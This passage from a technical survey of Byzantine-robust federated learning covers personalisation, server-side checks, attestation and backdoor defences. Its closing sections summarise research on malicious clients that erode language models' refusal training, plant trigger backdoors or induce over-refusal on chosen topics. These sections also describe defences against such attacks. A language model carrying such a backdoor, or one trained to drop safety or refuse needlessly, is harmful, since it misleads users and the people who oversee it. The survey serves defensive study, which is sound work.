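Ditto remains useful when most clients are malicious. No method that trains a single model from clients' messages can guarantee this. When the shared model fails badly, Ditto does about as well as each client training alone. Averaged over all the datasets and attacks, it beat the strongest robust method by about six points. When 10% of clients were malicious and sent enlarged updates, adding clipping at the server raised Ditto's accuracy from 69.5% to 81.3%.

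Each client chose λ using its own validation data, from a lower range of values if the attack was strong. The results therefore depend partly on the researchers' assumption that clients could tell when an attack was strong, which real clients might be unable to do. Clients must also train two models and keep the personal one between rounds. They can instead fit the personal model once at the end, but this worked less well under a strong attack, perhaps because the attack had corrupted the shared model before the personal model could benefit from it.

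### Sharing only part of the model

A client can also keep only the last layer of its model private. In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning* (Toso, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), all clients share a representation, the part of the network that turns an input into a list of features. Each client has its own linear output layer, or head, which turns the features into a prediction. If two hospitals use different scales to grade the same disease, they can share the representation and keep separate heads.

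A round has three steps:

1. Each client fits its head to its own data, using the current representation.
2. It computes the gradient for the representation on a separate batch, updates its client momentum and sends the momentum to the server.
3. The server combines the momenta with a robust rule and updates the representation.

The method assumes that every honest client can predict its labels from the same true representation, apart from random noise. Near that representation, well-fitted heads account for the differences between clients, and the honest clients' gradients for the shared part all approach zero. This recreates, for the shared part only, the situation where one model suits every client.

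Toso and colleagues proved a bound on the representation's squared gradient that has no term for persistent differences between clients. An error proportional to κ/m remains, where m is the number of examples per client, so it shrinks with more data but not with more rounds. Besides a true shared representation, the proof assumes several strong conditions: training starts close to that representation, κ is small enough, and clients fit their heads exactly and draw fresh data in every round. The guarantee does not apply if clients need different features.

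The experiments compared the method with a single shared model, using nearest-neighbour mixing in both cases. With 50 honest and five Byzantine clients per round, the method's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 38 to 42 points higher, reaching about 88% under the mimic attack. Much of this gain reflects an easier task, because each client held only two of the ten classes. A personal head had to distinguish those two, while the shared model had to choose among all ten. A head that always predicted its client's more common class would be right at least half the time, about as often as the shared model was.

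On FEMNIST, where clients' data differed naturally because each client was one writer, the gain was 19 to 22 points. Accuracy stayed near 90% under the mimic attack even with ten honest and five Byzantine clients. The gain was smaller when the researchers predicted exam scores at 139 schools. The squared error fell by between 3.5% and 17.7%, to about 0.63, compared with 0.88 for predicting each school's average. None of these comparisons included Ditto.

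### How much to collaborate

Personalisation gives up the single model that federated training usually aims to produce. A new hospital with no labelled data can't fit a head or train a personal model, so it must still use a shared model, with its error floor. Personalisation also doesn't help a client whose own labels are wrong, because it treats that client's data as correct.

Clients that do personalise have to decide how much to rely on the others. Allouah, El Mrini and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Personalization in Federated Learning to Mitigate Adversarial Clients*, study clients that each want to estimate the average of their own data distribution. A client gives weight γ to the output of a robust rule and 1 − γ to its own estimate. If there are many honest clients, the γ that minimises the researchers' error bound is

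γ = (σ²/m) / ((κ + 1)σ²/m + D² + κΔ²).

D is the distance between this client's true average and the average for all honest clients, and Δ² is the mean of D² across honest clients. The table applies the formula with σ²/m = 1 and Δ² = 0.25.

| Client | No Byzantine clients (κ = 0) | κ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Typical (D² = 0.25) | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Unusual (D² = 4) | 0.20 | 0.16 |

Byzantine clients halve the amount of collaboration that is best for a typical client. An unusual client should rely mostly on its own data, with or without Byzantine clients. In a simulation where 150 of 600 clients were Byzantine, choosing the right γ halved the error compared with learning alone. When clients differ enough, or a client's own task is simple enough, learning alone can be better than full collaboration.

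The best γ depends on D, which a client can't observe directly. The client can try several values of γ on data it has set aside, as in Ditto, but that works poorly if it has only a handful of examples. If its data is also unusual, other clients' data can't make up for the shortage.

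## Checking clients' work with trusted data, repeated computation or hardware

A server can exceed the one-half limit on faulty clients if it has evidence besides the clients' updates. With a few reliable examples, it may be able to tell which of two equally large groups of clients is sending updates that lower the loss. Evidence can also come from clients that repeat each other's computations, or from hardware that records which program a client ran.

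### Testing updates on the server's own examples

In *Zeno* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2018), the server scores each client's gradient u by how much it would reduce the loss on examples that the server holds. The score is

f(w) − f(w − ηu) − ρ‖u‖²,

where f is the loss on those examples and ρ is a small constant. The first two terms measure how far a trial step lowers the loss. The last term penalises long gradients, because a short one does less harm if the score is wrong. The server then averages the n − b gradients with the highest scores. It draws new examples in each round after the gradients arrive, so attackers can't tailor their gradients to them.

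Suppose the loss is ½w² and the model is at w = 1, so the true gradient is 1. Two honest clients send 1.0 and 0.9, and three Byzantine clients send −1. The median is −1, which would move the model the wrong way. With η = 0.1, a trial step lowers the loss by 0.095 for the first honest gradient and by 0.086 for the second, but raises it by 0.105 for each Byzantine one. With b = 3, the server keeps the two honest gradients, whose average is 0.95.

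The guarantee requires only one honest client, and different clients may be Byzantine in each round. When exactly b clients are Byzantine, the error floor in the bound is 2σ²/(n − b), which is 0.25σ² with 12 Byzantine clients out of 20 and 2σ² with 19. Overestimating b weakens the guarantee. If the designer sets b = 12 but only four clients are Byzantine, the error floor rises to 4.5σ², because the proof must allow for an unlucky choice among the 16 honest gradients.

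Xie and colleagues tested Zeno on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients. When 12 of them sent reversed gradients, Zeno was the only method tested that avoided catastrophic divergence, though it converged more slowly than training without failures. The server used only four examples per round to score the gradients, and using one also worked.

However, the proof assumes that the server's examples give an unbiased estimate of the overall loss. In the tests where clients had different data, the server held the entire training set, so it didn't need federated learning to access the data.

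### Weighting updates by a small clean set

*FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020) asks for much less data. The server collects a small clean set, by default 100 examples, and in each round computes its own update g₀ from it. It gives client i's update gᵢ a trust score, based on the cosine of the angle between the two updates:

TSᵢ = max(0, cos(gᵢ, g₀)).

The cosine is 1 if the updates point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and negative if they point in broadly opposite directions. The server rescales every client's update to the length of g₀ and takes an average weighted by trust:

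g = Σᵢ TSᵢ · (‖g₀‖/‖gᵢ‖) · gᵢ / Σᵢ TSᵢ.

The following example has two parameters, a server update of (1, 0), and a Byzantine majority.

| Client | Update | Trust score | Rescaled update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | (0.8, 0.6) |
| Honest | (1.6, −1.2) | 0.8 | (0.8, −0.6) |
| Byzantine | (−100, 0) | 0 | No influence |
| Byzantine | (−100, 0) | 0 | No influence |
| Byzantine | (60, 80) | 0.6 | (0.6, 0.8) |

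The result is about (0.75, 0.22), whereas the plain average is (−27.5, 15.9). The last attacker keeps some influence because its update points partly in the right direction. This attacker can push the model sideways, but no client can push the model against g₀.

Cao and colleagues also designed an attack against FLTrust, in which the attacker knows every client's update and the server's. With 20% of clients malicious, this attack raised FLTrust's error on CIFAR-10 from 18% to 20%. The coordinate-wise median had an error of 82% under the same attack, and federated averaging had an error of 16% without an attack.

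FLTrust also withstood malicious majorities, though the paper gives different limits in different places. On a version of MNIST where clients' data differed, and under the attack designed against FLTrust, the limit is up to 90% malicious clients in one passage but only "over 40%" in another. The second set of limits, which covers all six datasets, ranges from about 40% to 60%. The paper's summary uses this range, and it is the safer one to plan with.

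The clean set is too small to train an accurate model without the clients' data. On the same version of MNIST, a model trained on the 100 clean examples alone had an error of 21%, compared with 5% for FLTrust. Without clipping negative scores to zero, FLTrust's error was 28% even with no attackers.

### When the clean set is unrepresentative

Cao and colleagues tested biased clean sets by drawing a growing share of the examples from a single class. Each cell gives the error without an attack, then the error when 20% of clients are malicious and use the attack designed against FLTrust.

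| Share of clean set from one class | MNIST, differing data | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (balanced) | 5% / 6% | 18% / 20% |
| 40% | 6% / 8% | 18% / 27% |
| 60% | 8% / 13% | 21% / 68% |
| 80% | 11% / 90% | 90% / 90% |
| 100% | 80% / 90% | 90% / 90% |

With ten classes, an error of 90% is no better than guessing. A moderate bias did little harm without attackers. At a bias of 60%, the CIFAR-10 model looked almost normal until the attack began, so a designer who tests only with honest clients could miss the problem.

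The formula gives every rescaled update the length of g₀, so training stops wherever the clean set's gradient is zero. The clean set therefore completely determines the result for a model with only one parameter. In the earlier example of six honest clients with a = 0 and two with a = 1, a clean set that represents all eight leads to the correct w = 0.25. A clean set collected only from the majority leads to w = 0, because the two unusual clients get a trust score of zero whenever their updates would increase w. A model with many parameters can fit the clean set in many ways, so the clients' data has more influence over the result.

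The convergence theorem covers any number of malicious clients, but it requires a strongly convex loss and assumes that the clean set and all the clients' data come from the same source. Its error bound is roughly proportional to √(d/m), where d is the number of parameters and m is now the size of the clean set. With a million parameters and 100 clean examples, that factor is 100, so the bound is too loose to be of much use for neural networks. The bound doesn't improve as honest clients join, since it has to hold even if every client is malicious.

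The server's operator also has to keep the clean set free of poisoned examples. Cao and colleagues suggest having employees create or label the examples, and note that Google had employees type on its phone keyboard for this purpose. Creating such a set is easy for handwritten digits but much harder for rare diseases or minority languages, where the operator may not know what a representative set would contain.

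### Giving several clients the same work

If clients share a dataset, the server can have several of them compute the same gradient and compare the results. *DRACO* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2018) uses this to recover the exact sum of the correct gradients in every round, so the final model is identical to the one training would produce without attackers.

To withstand b Byzantine clients, at least 2b + 1 clients must compute each gradient. With b = 2, that means five. Four would not be enough, because two false copies could tie with two correct ones. With 15 clients and 15 batches of data, a round runs as follows:

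1. The server divides the clients into three groups of five and gives each group five batches.
2. Every client in a group computes the gradients of the same five batches and sends their sum.
3. The server takes a majority vote within each group. At most two of the five answers are false, so the correct sum wins.
4. The server adds the three winning sums and takes a step.

The clients compute 75 gradients instead of 15, so each does five times the work. Chen and colleagues proved that no scheme can guarantee the exact answer with fewer copies. Their second scheme uses the same number of copies, but each client sends a weighted combination of gradients from overlapping batches, and the server solves equations to locate the false messages.

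DRACO becomes very inefficient when b grows with the number of clients. If 10% of 100 clients may be Byzantine, 21 clients must compute each gradient, so all 100 do the useful work of about five. With 1,000 clients, 201 must compute each gradient, and the useful work is still that of about five. DRACO therefore suits systems where the number of faults stays small as the system grows. Its advantage over methods that use client records is that attackers gain nothing by changing identity between rounds.

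In a test with 45 clients, five of them Byzantine, Chen and colleagues trained a 152-layer image classifier. Each round took about 68 seconds with DRACO, 30 seconds with the plain average and 254 seconds with the geometric median. DRACO raised the clients' computation time from 1.6 to 20.8 seconds, but sending messages still took longer. The server needed 212 seconds to compute the geometric median, so a rule that is faster to compute, such as the coordinate-wise median, would narrow or reverse DRACO's speed advantage.

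### Checking a random sample of the work

Recomputing a few randomly chosen gradients costs far less than repeating them all. The protocol in *Secure Distributed Training at Scale* works without a server, and its clients check one another:

1. A public random seed determines each client's batch. The client computes the gradient and publishes a hash, a short fingerprint that prevents it from changing the gradient later.
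2. The clients combine their gradients using centred clipping, with each client responsible for one part of the vector.
3. They jointly generate a random number that no client can predict or control. It selects the validators and the clients they will check.
4. Each validator recomputes one client's gradient from the public batch, instead of computing a new gradient of its own.
5. If the result doesn't match the hash, the validator accuses the client. Everyone then recomputes the gradient, and bans the client if the accusation is true or the validator if it is false.

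A separate random test catches clients that combine the gradients incorrectly. Centred clipping limits the damage an attacker can do before a validator catches it. The next table compares the two approaches for 15 clients, two of them Byzantine.

| | DRACO | Random checks, two validators |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients computed per round | 75 | 15 |
| Different gradients used for training | 15 | 13 |
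| Harm from a false gradient | None | Limited by clipping |

If the selection is uniform, an honest validator checks any given attacker in about 12% of rounds. An attacker can choose to attack rarely, but then it does less harm.

If the same minority of clients is Byzantine throughout, each can attack only a limited number of times on average before the others ban it. The protocol's bound on the number of rounds needed to reach a gradient of length ε therefore has a main term of order σ²/(nε⁴), the same as without attackers, and a term due to attacks that grows only as 1/ε². For client momentum, the corresponding term due to Byzantine clients is δσ²/ε⁴. When ε is small enough, Byzantine clients add only a small fraction to the number of rounds the protocol needs. None of the earlier bounds for methods based on updates alone has this property.

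In experiments on CIFAR-10, seven of 16 clients behaved honestly for 1,000 steps and then attacked in every step. The other nine clients usually banned all seven within 150 steps. With strong clipping, one validator was enough to counter every attack except the small shifts of Baruch and colleagues, which required two. Two validators used an eighth of the computing power, and accuracy quickly returned to its earlier level under every attack. The protocol also caught clients that trained on false labels, because validators used the correct public labels.

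### Why private data rules out both methods

DRACO needs several clients to hold the same batch, and a validator needs the data behind the gradient it checks. A hospital can't satisfy either requirement without giving its patients' records to other hospitals. Sharing the records would also make much of the federated procedure pointless, since the hospitals could train on the pooled data.

Even a checker with access to the records could not confirm that they were correct by recomputing the gradient, because a gradient computed from a false diagnosis can be reproduced exactly. *Secure Distributed Training at Scale* assumes shared data partly because differences between clients' data make some minimum error unavoidable.

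Even with public data, exact comparisons work only if honest clients get identical results from the same computation, but different processors may round numbers differently. The designer has to control the hardware and software closely enough that these differences are not mistaken for fraud.

### Proving which program ran

Remote attestation checks a client's program without requiring the client to hand over its data. The client's processor has a protected area, known as a trusted execution environment, that the rest of the device's software can't alter. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats*, use one in a system called Sentinel. A round has four main steps:

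1. The server sends the model and a fresh random number to a client. The client's training program contains extra instructions that report what it does.
2. As the client trains, a recorder in the protected area logs the order in which the program's parts run. It also monitors important variables, including the loaded dataset, the learning rate, the gradients and the model's parameters.
3. The protected area signs the log, the update and the random number with a secret key. The random number prevents the client from reusing an old report.
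4. The server verifies the signature and compares the log with the expected behaviour. It averages only the updates that pass.

Zhang and colleagues tested Sentinel with 100 clients on CIFAR-10 and a set of clothing images. Some attacks redirected the program to a malicious training routine, and others replaced the honest update in memory. Sentinel reduced the success rate of backdoor attacks to 0% in all eight settings, while under FLTrust it ranged from 0.1% to 49.5%. These attacks all tampered with the running program, which Sentinel monitors, so the result doesn't extend to attacks that leave the program unchanged.

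Zhang and colleagues say that Sentinel had the highest ordinary accuracy under attacks meant to ruin the whole model, but their results are less decisive. On CIFAR-10 with similar data, the coordinate-wise median reached 68.5% under the redirection attack and Sentinel reached 67.2%.

On Raspberry Pi computers, attestation lengthened training by about 9% to 20% and increased memory use by less than 1%. The server checked each report in under 7 milliseconds. This overhead is modest, but every client needs suitable hardware, and the server's operator must trust the hardware's maker and the code that does the recording.

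An attestation report shows that the expected program ran on the data it loaded, but not that the data was genuine. If a hospital employee enters false diagnoses before training begins, or a phone's camera captures a forged image, the device will still pass every check. Sentinel is designed to counter attackers who break into a device's software, and it doesn't directly defend against manipulated sensors or physical tampering. It also can't detect a bug in the official program, because the device is still running the expected program.

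Like the zero-knowledge proofs mentioned earlier, attestation therefore narrows the failure model from arbitrary messages to bad data. Plain averaging is then an option against false labels, but not against invented inputs.

### How open training runs check contributors

Some recent large language models were trained on computing power that contributors lent over the internet. These projects usually train on public text, so they can use checks that private data would prevent. The largest such model in *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) has 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens (word fragments). Anyone with the required hardware could join without approval, and more than 20 participants did, according to the model card.

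Each participant took 30 local steps on assigned text and uploaded a compressed update. A validator then decided which updates to use:

1. It ran quick checks on every participant, for example that it was active and had the current model.
2. For some of the participants, it measured the loss on a small batch of text before and after applying their update. This is close to Zeno's score.
3. It compared the improvement on the participant's assigned text with the improvement on other text. An update that helped more on the other text received a negative score.
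4. It combined these results with a long-running ranking of participants and selected the best updates for the round.

The participants then rescaled the selected updates relative to their median length, so that no single one could dominate, and averaged them.

The third step discourages participants from copying someone else's update. An honestly trained update should help most on the text the participant trained on, while a copied update should help about equally on both samples. For a copied update, the result of a single comparison is therefore close to random, which is one reason a long-running ranking is useful. An attacker could still earn a high rank before attacking, a weakness the ranking shares with other client records.

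The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for LLaMA-2-70B, a model of similar size that Meta trained in a data centre on nearly twice as many tokens. Open participation can therefore produce a competitive model of that size. The score is not evidence of how well the checks would have worked against a determined attacker, since it would be the same if no one had attacked.

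In *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026), 330 contributor machines trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model over 40 days, each holding only one of the model's seven stages. A central gatekeeper verified the software package before admitting a machine. Like attestation, this check covers the program rather than its results.

In *INTELLECT-2* (2025), contributors generated text for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts at a task. They also submitted compact records of their computations. A verifier could check these records up to 100 times faster than the contributor had generated the text, and could save more time by checking only a random sample. Contributors earned rewards for valid work and penalties for invalid work.

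Random checks deter a contributor who cares about money if the expected loss from being caught exceeds what cheating saves. If the verifier checks 10% of the work, the lost reward and the penalty must together exceed ten times the saving. Someone who wants to damage the model may accept that loss, so a system that relies on rewards still needs to limit how much harm an unchecked contribution can do.

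## Guarding against behaviour hidden in the model

An attacker may prefer damage that nobody notices. A backdoor makes the model err only on inputs the attacker has chosen, such as images with a small mark in one corner, which ordinary tests rarely include. The convergence theorems in the earlier sections concern the honest clients' average loss, so they don't exclude backdoors.

### What an average leaves out

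Suppose the chosen inputs make up 0.01% of the honest clients' data, and the model gets all of them wrong. Overall accuracy falls by at most 0.01 percentage points. If each of these inputs has a loss of 5, together they add 0.0005 to the average loss. If each has a gradient of length 10, together they add at most 0.001 to the length of the average gradient, so a model whose gradient is otherwise zero has a squared gradient length of at most 0.000001. The unavoidable error floor, of order δζ², is 0.01 when δ and ζ² are both 0.1, or 10,000 times larger. Testing may also miss the problem, since a random test set of 10,000 examples has a 37% chance of containing none of these inputs.

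If the honest clients' data contains no inputs that trigger the backdoor, a neural network can fit that data perfectly and still have the backdoor, because no gradient from those clients pushes training to remove it.

### Planting a backdoor through updates

*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) showed that one client can plant a backdoor in a single round. If the client only trains on backdoored examples and sends the result, the backdoor has little effect, because averaging cancels most of the client's contribution and later training soon erases the rest. But if the client enlarges its update enough, its own model replaces the shared one. The attack exploits the weakness of averaging that Blanchard and colleagues had proved, and uses it for a subtler purpose. It works best near the end of training, when honest clients' updates are small.

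An enlarged update is easy to spot or shorten, so later attackers looked for backdoors that need smaller changes. In *Attack of the Tails*, Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) used inputs that are natural but rare. In one test, the attacker labelled photographs of a particular airline's planes as trucks. The honest clients trained on CIFAR-10, which contains no pictures of that airline's planes, so they had no correctly labelled examples to counter the error. When honest clients held half of the rare images with correct labels, the attack weakened but still worked fairly well.

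The attacker took part in one round out of ten. An attacker who could send any update defeated clipping, weak noise, Krum, MultiKrum and an approximate geometric median while keeping the update within the permitted length. Krum helped this attacker, because a server that selects the malicious update discards all the honest ones. An attacker who could only alter their data did worse. On CIFAR-10, Krum and MultiKrum usually rejected this attacker's updates, but clipping and the geometric median did not stop the attack.

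Despite its success, Krum also excluded updates from honest clients. In another test, ten honest clients held correctly labelled pictures of the same airline's planes, and Krum never selected an update from any of them. MultiKrum selected their updates only occasionally, when several of these clients took part in the same round.

### Why backdoors are hard to rule out

Wang and colleagues also proved a link between backdoors and adversarial examples, which are inputs with a small alteration that makes a model err. Suppose that altering each of k chosen inputs by at most ε would produce the answer the attacker wants. The proof changes the weights of one layer so that two conditions hold:

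1. Every ordinary input gives the same output from that layer as before.
2. Every chosen input, unaltered, gives the output that its altered version used to give.

These conditions are linear equations in the weights. If they have a solution, there is one that changes the weights by at most

ε√k / ρ,

where ρ is small when the layer responds to different inputs in nearly the same way. With ε = 0.1, k = 100 and ρ = 10, the change is at most 0.1. A model that small alterations can fool may therefore have a backdoored version very close to it, and a limit on how far the model moves would not exclude that version.

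The theorem holds under the demanding condition that the layer has at least as many input values as there are ordinary and chosen examples combined, which means more than 50,000 for the CIFAR-10 training set. The theorem shows that a backdoored model exists, but not that an attacker can steer the server to it.

They also show that deciding whether a network differs from the correct function on any input is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. Particular backdoors may still be easy to find.

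### Limiting updates and adding noise

Norm clipping shortens any update that exceeds a maximum length, which limits each client's influence much as centred clipping does. With a maximum length of 1 and ten clients per round, one client can move the model by at most 0.1 per round. The limit stops a client from replacing the model in one round, and it works with secure aggregation if clients can prove that their updates are short enough. But an attacker who takes part 100 times can still move the model by up to 10 in total. Honest clients' updates tend to reverse changes that make the model worse on their own data, but not changes that affect only inputs they don't have.

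Noise added to the averaged model can drown out small malicious changes. In Wang and colleagues' tests, enough noise stopped the rare-input backdoor but also reduced overall accuracy, and accuracy on the rare planes fell even more. Neither clipping nor noise by itself guarantees a correct output for a given input.

### Certificates for individual predictions

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *CRFL*, combined clipping and noise in a way that does give a guarantee. After averaging the updates in each round, the server does the following:

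1. It shortens the whole model, not just the updates, to a length of at most ρ.
2. It adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every parameter and broadcasts the result.
3. After the last round, it makes 1,000 noisy copies of the shortened model. For each input, the copies vote on the answer.

Each answer comes with a certified radius. If the attackers altered their training examples by less than this radius, the vote would have been the same without the attack. The proof first bounds the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the noisy models with and without the attack. It then shows that the winner can't change if this divergence is at most

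−ln(1 − (√p₁ − √p₂)²),

where p₁ and p₂ are the winner's and runner-up's shares of the vote, adjusted for sampling error. With shares of 70% and 10%, the limit is 0.32.

In theory, honest rounds after the attack strengthen the certificate, because each multiplies the bound on the divergence by a factor below one. At ρ = 3σ this factor is 0.997, so 100 rounds reduce the bound by about 24%. But softmax regression on MNIST has 7,850 parameters, so the noise vector would be about 30 times as long as the model's parameter vector. With less noise, the factor is so close to one that extra rounds hardly matter. In the experiments, longer training didn't increase the largest certified radius.

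The guarantee requires a convex loss, which neural networks don't have, and all the experiments used softmax regression. It also assumes that the attackers all act in a single round, compute their updates from altered data, and then scale them by a known factor, so it doesn't cover clients that can send arbitrary updates. Xie and colleagues suggest that the analysis could extend to attacks at regular intervals.

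Fang and Chen (2023), in *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning*, tested CRFL against a stronger attack and found that the defence succeeded only with enough noise to greatly reduce accuracy. The method in *A Whole-Process Certifiably Robust Aggregation Method Against Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) gave larger certified radii than CRFL and, in one setting with ten clients, raised accuracy from 70.2% to 73.4%.

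### Removing a backdoor afterwards

Pruning deletes the parts of a network that stay inactive on clean data, in the hope that the backdoor depends on them. It offers no guarantee, because a backdoor can also use parts that the model needs for ordinary inputs. The server needs clean examples that represent all the clients' data, and Wang and colleagues point out that this may conflict with privacy. If the examples are unrepresentative, pruning may delete what the model has learned about unusual honest inputs.

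The server can instead fine-tune the finished model by training it a little further on clean examples. Like pruning, this works best if the backdoor depends on small changes to the model. An attacker can respond by making larger changes, so that removing the backdoor would also ruin ordinary accuracy.

### Hammer and Anvil

Defences often look effective when the attacker does not try to evade them. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) tested a simple backdoor in a federation of four clients. The backdoor succeeded 94.9% of the time with plain averaging, 49.8% with the coordinate-wise median and 6.4% with Krum. Krum performed well even though four clients are too few for its original guarantee to apply.

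In *Hammer and Anvil*, Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested defences against a much stronger attacker, who controls up to eight of 20 clients and can coordinate them freely. The attacker knows the server's aggregation rule and settings, and sees every honest update in a round before sending its own. Few real attackers would know this much, but this attacker, like the Byzantine client, is deliberately a worst case.

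They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with six existing defences and their own version of fine-tuning, which limits the length of each gradient to keep training stable. One malicious client was enough to defeat norm clipping, Krum or fine-tuning. Two defeated FLAME, which groups updates by direction before clipping them and adding noise. Two also defeated both versions of median of means, which takes the median of random groups' averages, much like bucketing. It took four to defeat Multi-Metrics, which compares updates using three measures of distance. With eight malicious clients, the backdoor worked at least 98% of the time against every defence.

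Their explanation is that each defence covers only one end of a range:

- **Large distortions.** Aggregation rules and outlier detection remove or limit updates that are far from the honest average. An attacker can stay just close enough to be accepted.
- **Small distortions.** Fine-tuning and pruning remove weakly planted backdoors. An attacker can send larger updates that plant the backdoor more firmly.

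Combining two defences of the same kind doesn't fix the weakness they share. FLAME has three parts, but they don't stop many clients from making small changes together. Fenaux and colleagues therefore added fine-tuning to each of the other six defences. The server fine-tuned the model on 2,000 clean images, or 4% of the training data, which is slightly less than one client's share. Fenaux and colleagues counted a defence as broken if the backdoor worked at least half the time.

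| First defence | Malicious clients needed to break it alone | Needed after adding fine-tuning | Backdoor success after fine-tuning | Ordinary accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 2 | More than 8 | 13.7% | 74.9% |
| Krum | 1 | More than 8 | 26.9% | 76.0% |
| Multi-Metrics | 4 | More than 8 | 35.5% | 79.6% |
| Norm clipping | 1 | 4 | 67.9% | 83.5% |
| Median of means | 2 | 2 | 84.7% | 79.1% |
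| Repeated median of means | 2 | 2 | 94.3% | 81.2% |

The first three combinations also worked when clients' data differed and when the researchers used MNIST instead. Median of means probably gained so little because it limits each parameter separately. A shift of 0.001 in each of a million parameters moves the model a Euclidean distance of 1, which may be too far for fine-tuning to reverse.

The researchers call the three best combinations "undefeated", which is generous, because a backdoor that works on 35.5% of the chosen inputs is still dangerous in a medical or security system. That figure isn't just ordinary error, since older, non-adaptive attacks mostly succeeded only 3% to 4% of the time against the same combinations. With eight malicious clients, adding fine-tuning also lowered accuracy by about five points for FLAME and about four for Krum.

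The theory is also incomplete. The experiments support, but don't prove, the conjecture that the two kinds of defence can together cover the whole range. The researchers argue that the best attack on the first defence is also the best attack on the combination, because both call for the largest distortion that the first defence will accept. They treat distance as the only thing that matters, but two updates at the same distance from the honest average could differ in how well their backdoors survive fine-tuning, and an attacker could search for the one that survives better. The researchers also didn't test the rare-input backdoors of Wang and colleagues, which may be harder to remove because a small set of ordinary images contains nothing that contradicts them.

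Like ordinary federated averaging, Multi-Metrics gives more weight to clients that report more examples, so a client can gain influence by lying about the size of its dataset. The server should cap or ignore the reported sizes.

### Weakening the safety training of language models

Organisations can also use federated learning to fine-tune a language model on private conversations. Clients usually use LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original model unchanged. Part of this training teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. An attacker can undermine this refusal training without a hidden trigger by training on harmful requests paired with compliant answers.

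In *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning*, Ye, Chai and colleagues (2024) tested an attack on Llama2-7B with ten clients, three of them malicious. They measured how often an automated judge rated the model's responses to harmful requests as safe. The attack cut that share from 66.2% to 26.0% when the honest clients trained on one collection of chatbot conversations. The model's helpfulness score barely changed, so a test of ordinary ability would not have revealed the damage. None of six robust methods raised the share of safe responses above 27.9%.

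They suggest that honest and malicious updates look alike because both teach the model to answer directly and in detail. When they compared the directions of the updates, the malicious clients' updates didn't form a separate group, and Krum gave no weight to two honest clients.

*Safe-FedLLM* (Tao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) later confirmed the problem on a newer model, Llama3.1-8B, by testing seven robust methods, again with 30% of clients malicious. The table gives the share of safe responses in both studies. The last column shows the researchers' own defences, which work in different ways.

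| Model and honest data | No attack | Plain average | Best robust method | Researchers' defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B, LMSYS-Chat | 66.2% | 26.0% | 27.9% | 84.2% |
| Llama2-7B, WildChat | 43.3% | 12.3% | 14.0% | 82.1% |
| Llama3.1-8B, LMSYS-Chat | 75.8% | 14.8% | 20.6% | 77.1% |
| Llama3.1-8B, WildChat | 53.9% | 7.9% | 7.7% | 51.4% |

Ye and colleagues repair the model after training instead of trying to identify the malicious clients. The server fine-tunes it on 1,000 examples of helpful answers and safe refusals generated by another language model. The repaired model is safer than the model trained without an attack, mainly because of the extra safety training. This method suits a general loss of safety, but it might miss a backdoor that responds only to a secret phrase, since the new examples wouldn't contain that phrase.

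Tao and colleagues instead train a simple classifier to distinguish honest updates from harmful ones before federated training starts. The classifier examines the LoRA changes in the model's first layer, and the server gives suspicious clients less weight. Because this evidence comes from outside the federated training, the defence can work without an honest majority. When half the clients were malicious, 75.4% of the model's responses were still safe.

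The classifier learned from the same kinds of harmful data that the attackers later used, so the tests don't show how it would handle an unfamiliar attack. It needs retraining for each new model, and its accuracy falls as training proceeds. The version in the table avoids this decline by having each client train a second set of LoRA parameters only for inspection. This roughly doubles memory use, and a malicious client could train the inspected set on harmless data while sending a harmful update from the other. The method therefore works better against clients that follow the training procedure on bad data than against clients that can send any update.

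### Triggers in language models

Robust aggregation has a more mixed record against trigger-activated backdoors in language models. *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (Zhao, Hu and Liu, 2026) studies honest clients that unknowingly collect poisoned examples from public sources. With ten clients, poisoning 2% of each client's data made the backdoor work more than 70% of the time. Krum and FreqFed, which looks for unusual frequency patterns in updates, kept the backdoor's success rate near zero while fewer than half the clients had poisoned data, but both failed once most clients had it.

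FreqFed did much worse in *FedGraph* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), where up to four of ten clients were malicious and slightly enlarged their updates. On a Llama 2 model, backdoors that produced negative opinions worked 44% to 92% of the time with plain averaging and 53% to 94% with FreqFed. The tasks and attacks differed from those of Zhao and colleagues, so a good result against one backdoor is little evidence of how well a defence will work against another.

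Chen and colleagues noticed that malicious updates resembled each other more closely than honest ones did. Their defence links clients whose updates point in similar directions and excludes clients with an unusual pattern of links. It reduced the success rate of the negative-opinion backdoors on that model to zero. The defence is advertised as keeping attacks' success rate below 10%, but the rate was 29% to 50% when the attack aimed to make the model misjudge a text's sentiment. The backdoor probably caused few of these errors, since the model made them about as often without the trigger.

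Like FoolsGold, this defence relies on malicious clients sending updates that are too similar, so a lone attacker or a group that varies its updates might evade it. Ye and colleagues found no such similarity among clients that trained on varied harmful requests.

Attackers can also make a model refuse too much. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) found that malicious clients could make a federated model refuse to discuss a chosen topic by training on refusals. A safety test that only counts harmful answers would not detect this, so designers also need to test the model with harmless questions on many subjects.

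Some newer defences screen the data before training. In *FedDetox* (2026), a large safety classifier trains a small one that removes harmful examples on each client's device. *ProtegoFed* (2026) looks for backdoored examples using information from several clients, because one client's data may not be enough to recognise them. Such screening can help honest clients that have collected bad data by accident, even when most clients have done so, but a malicious client can skip it.

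## Testing a defence before relying on it

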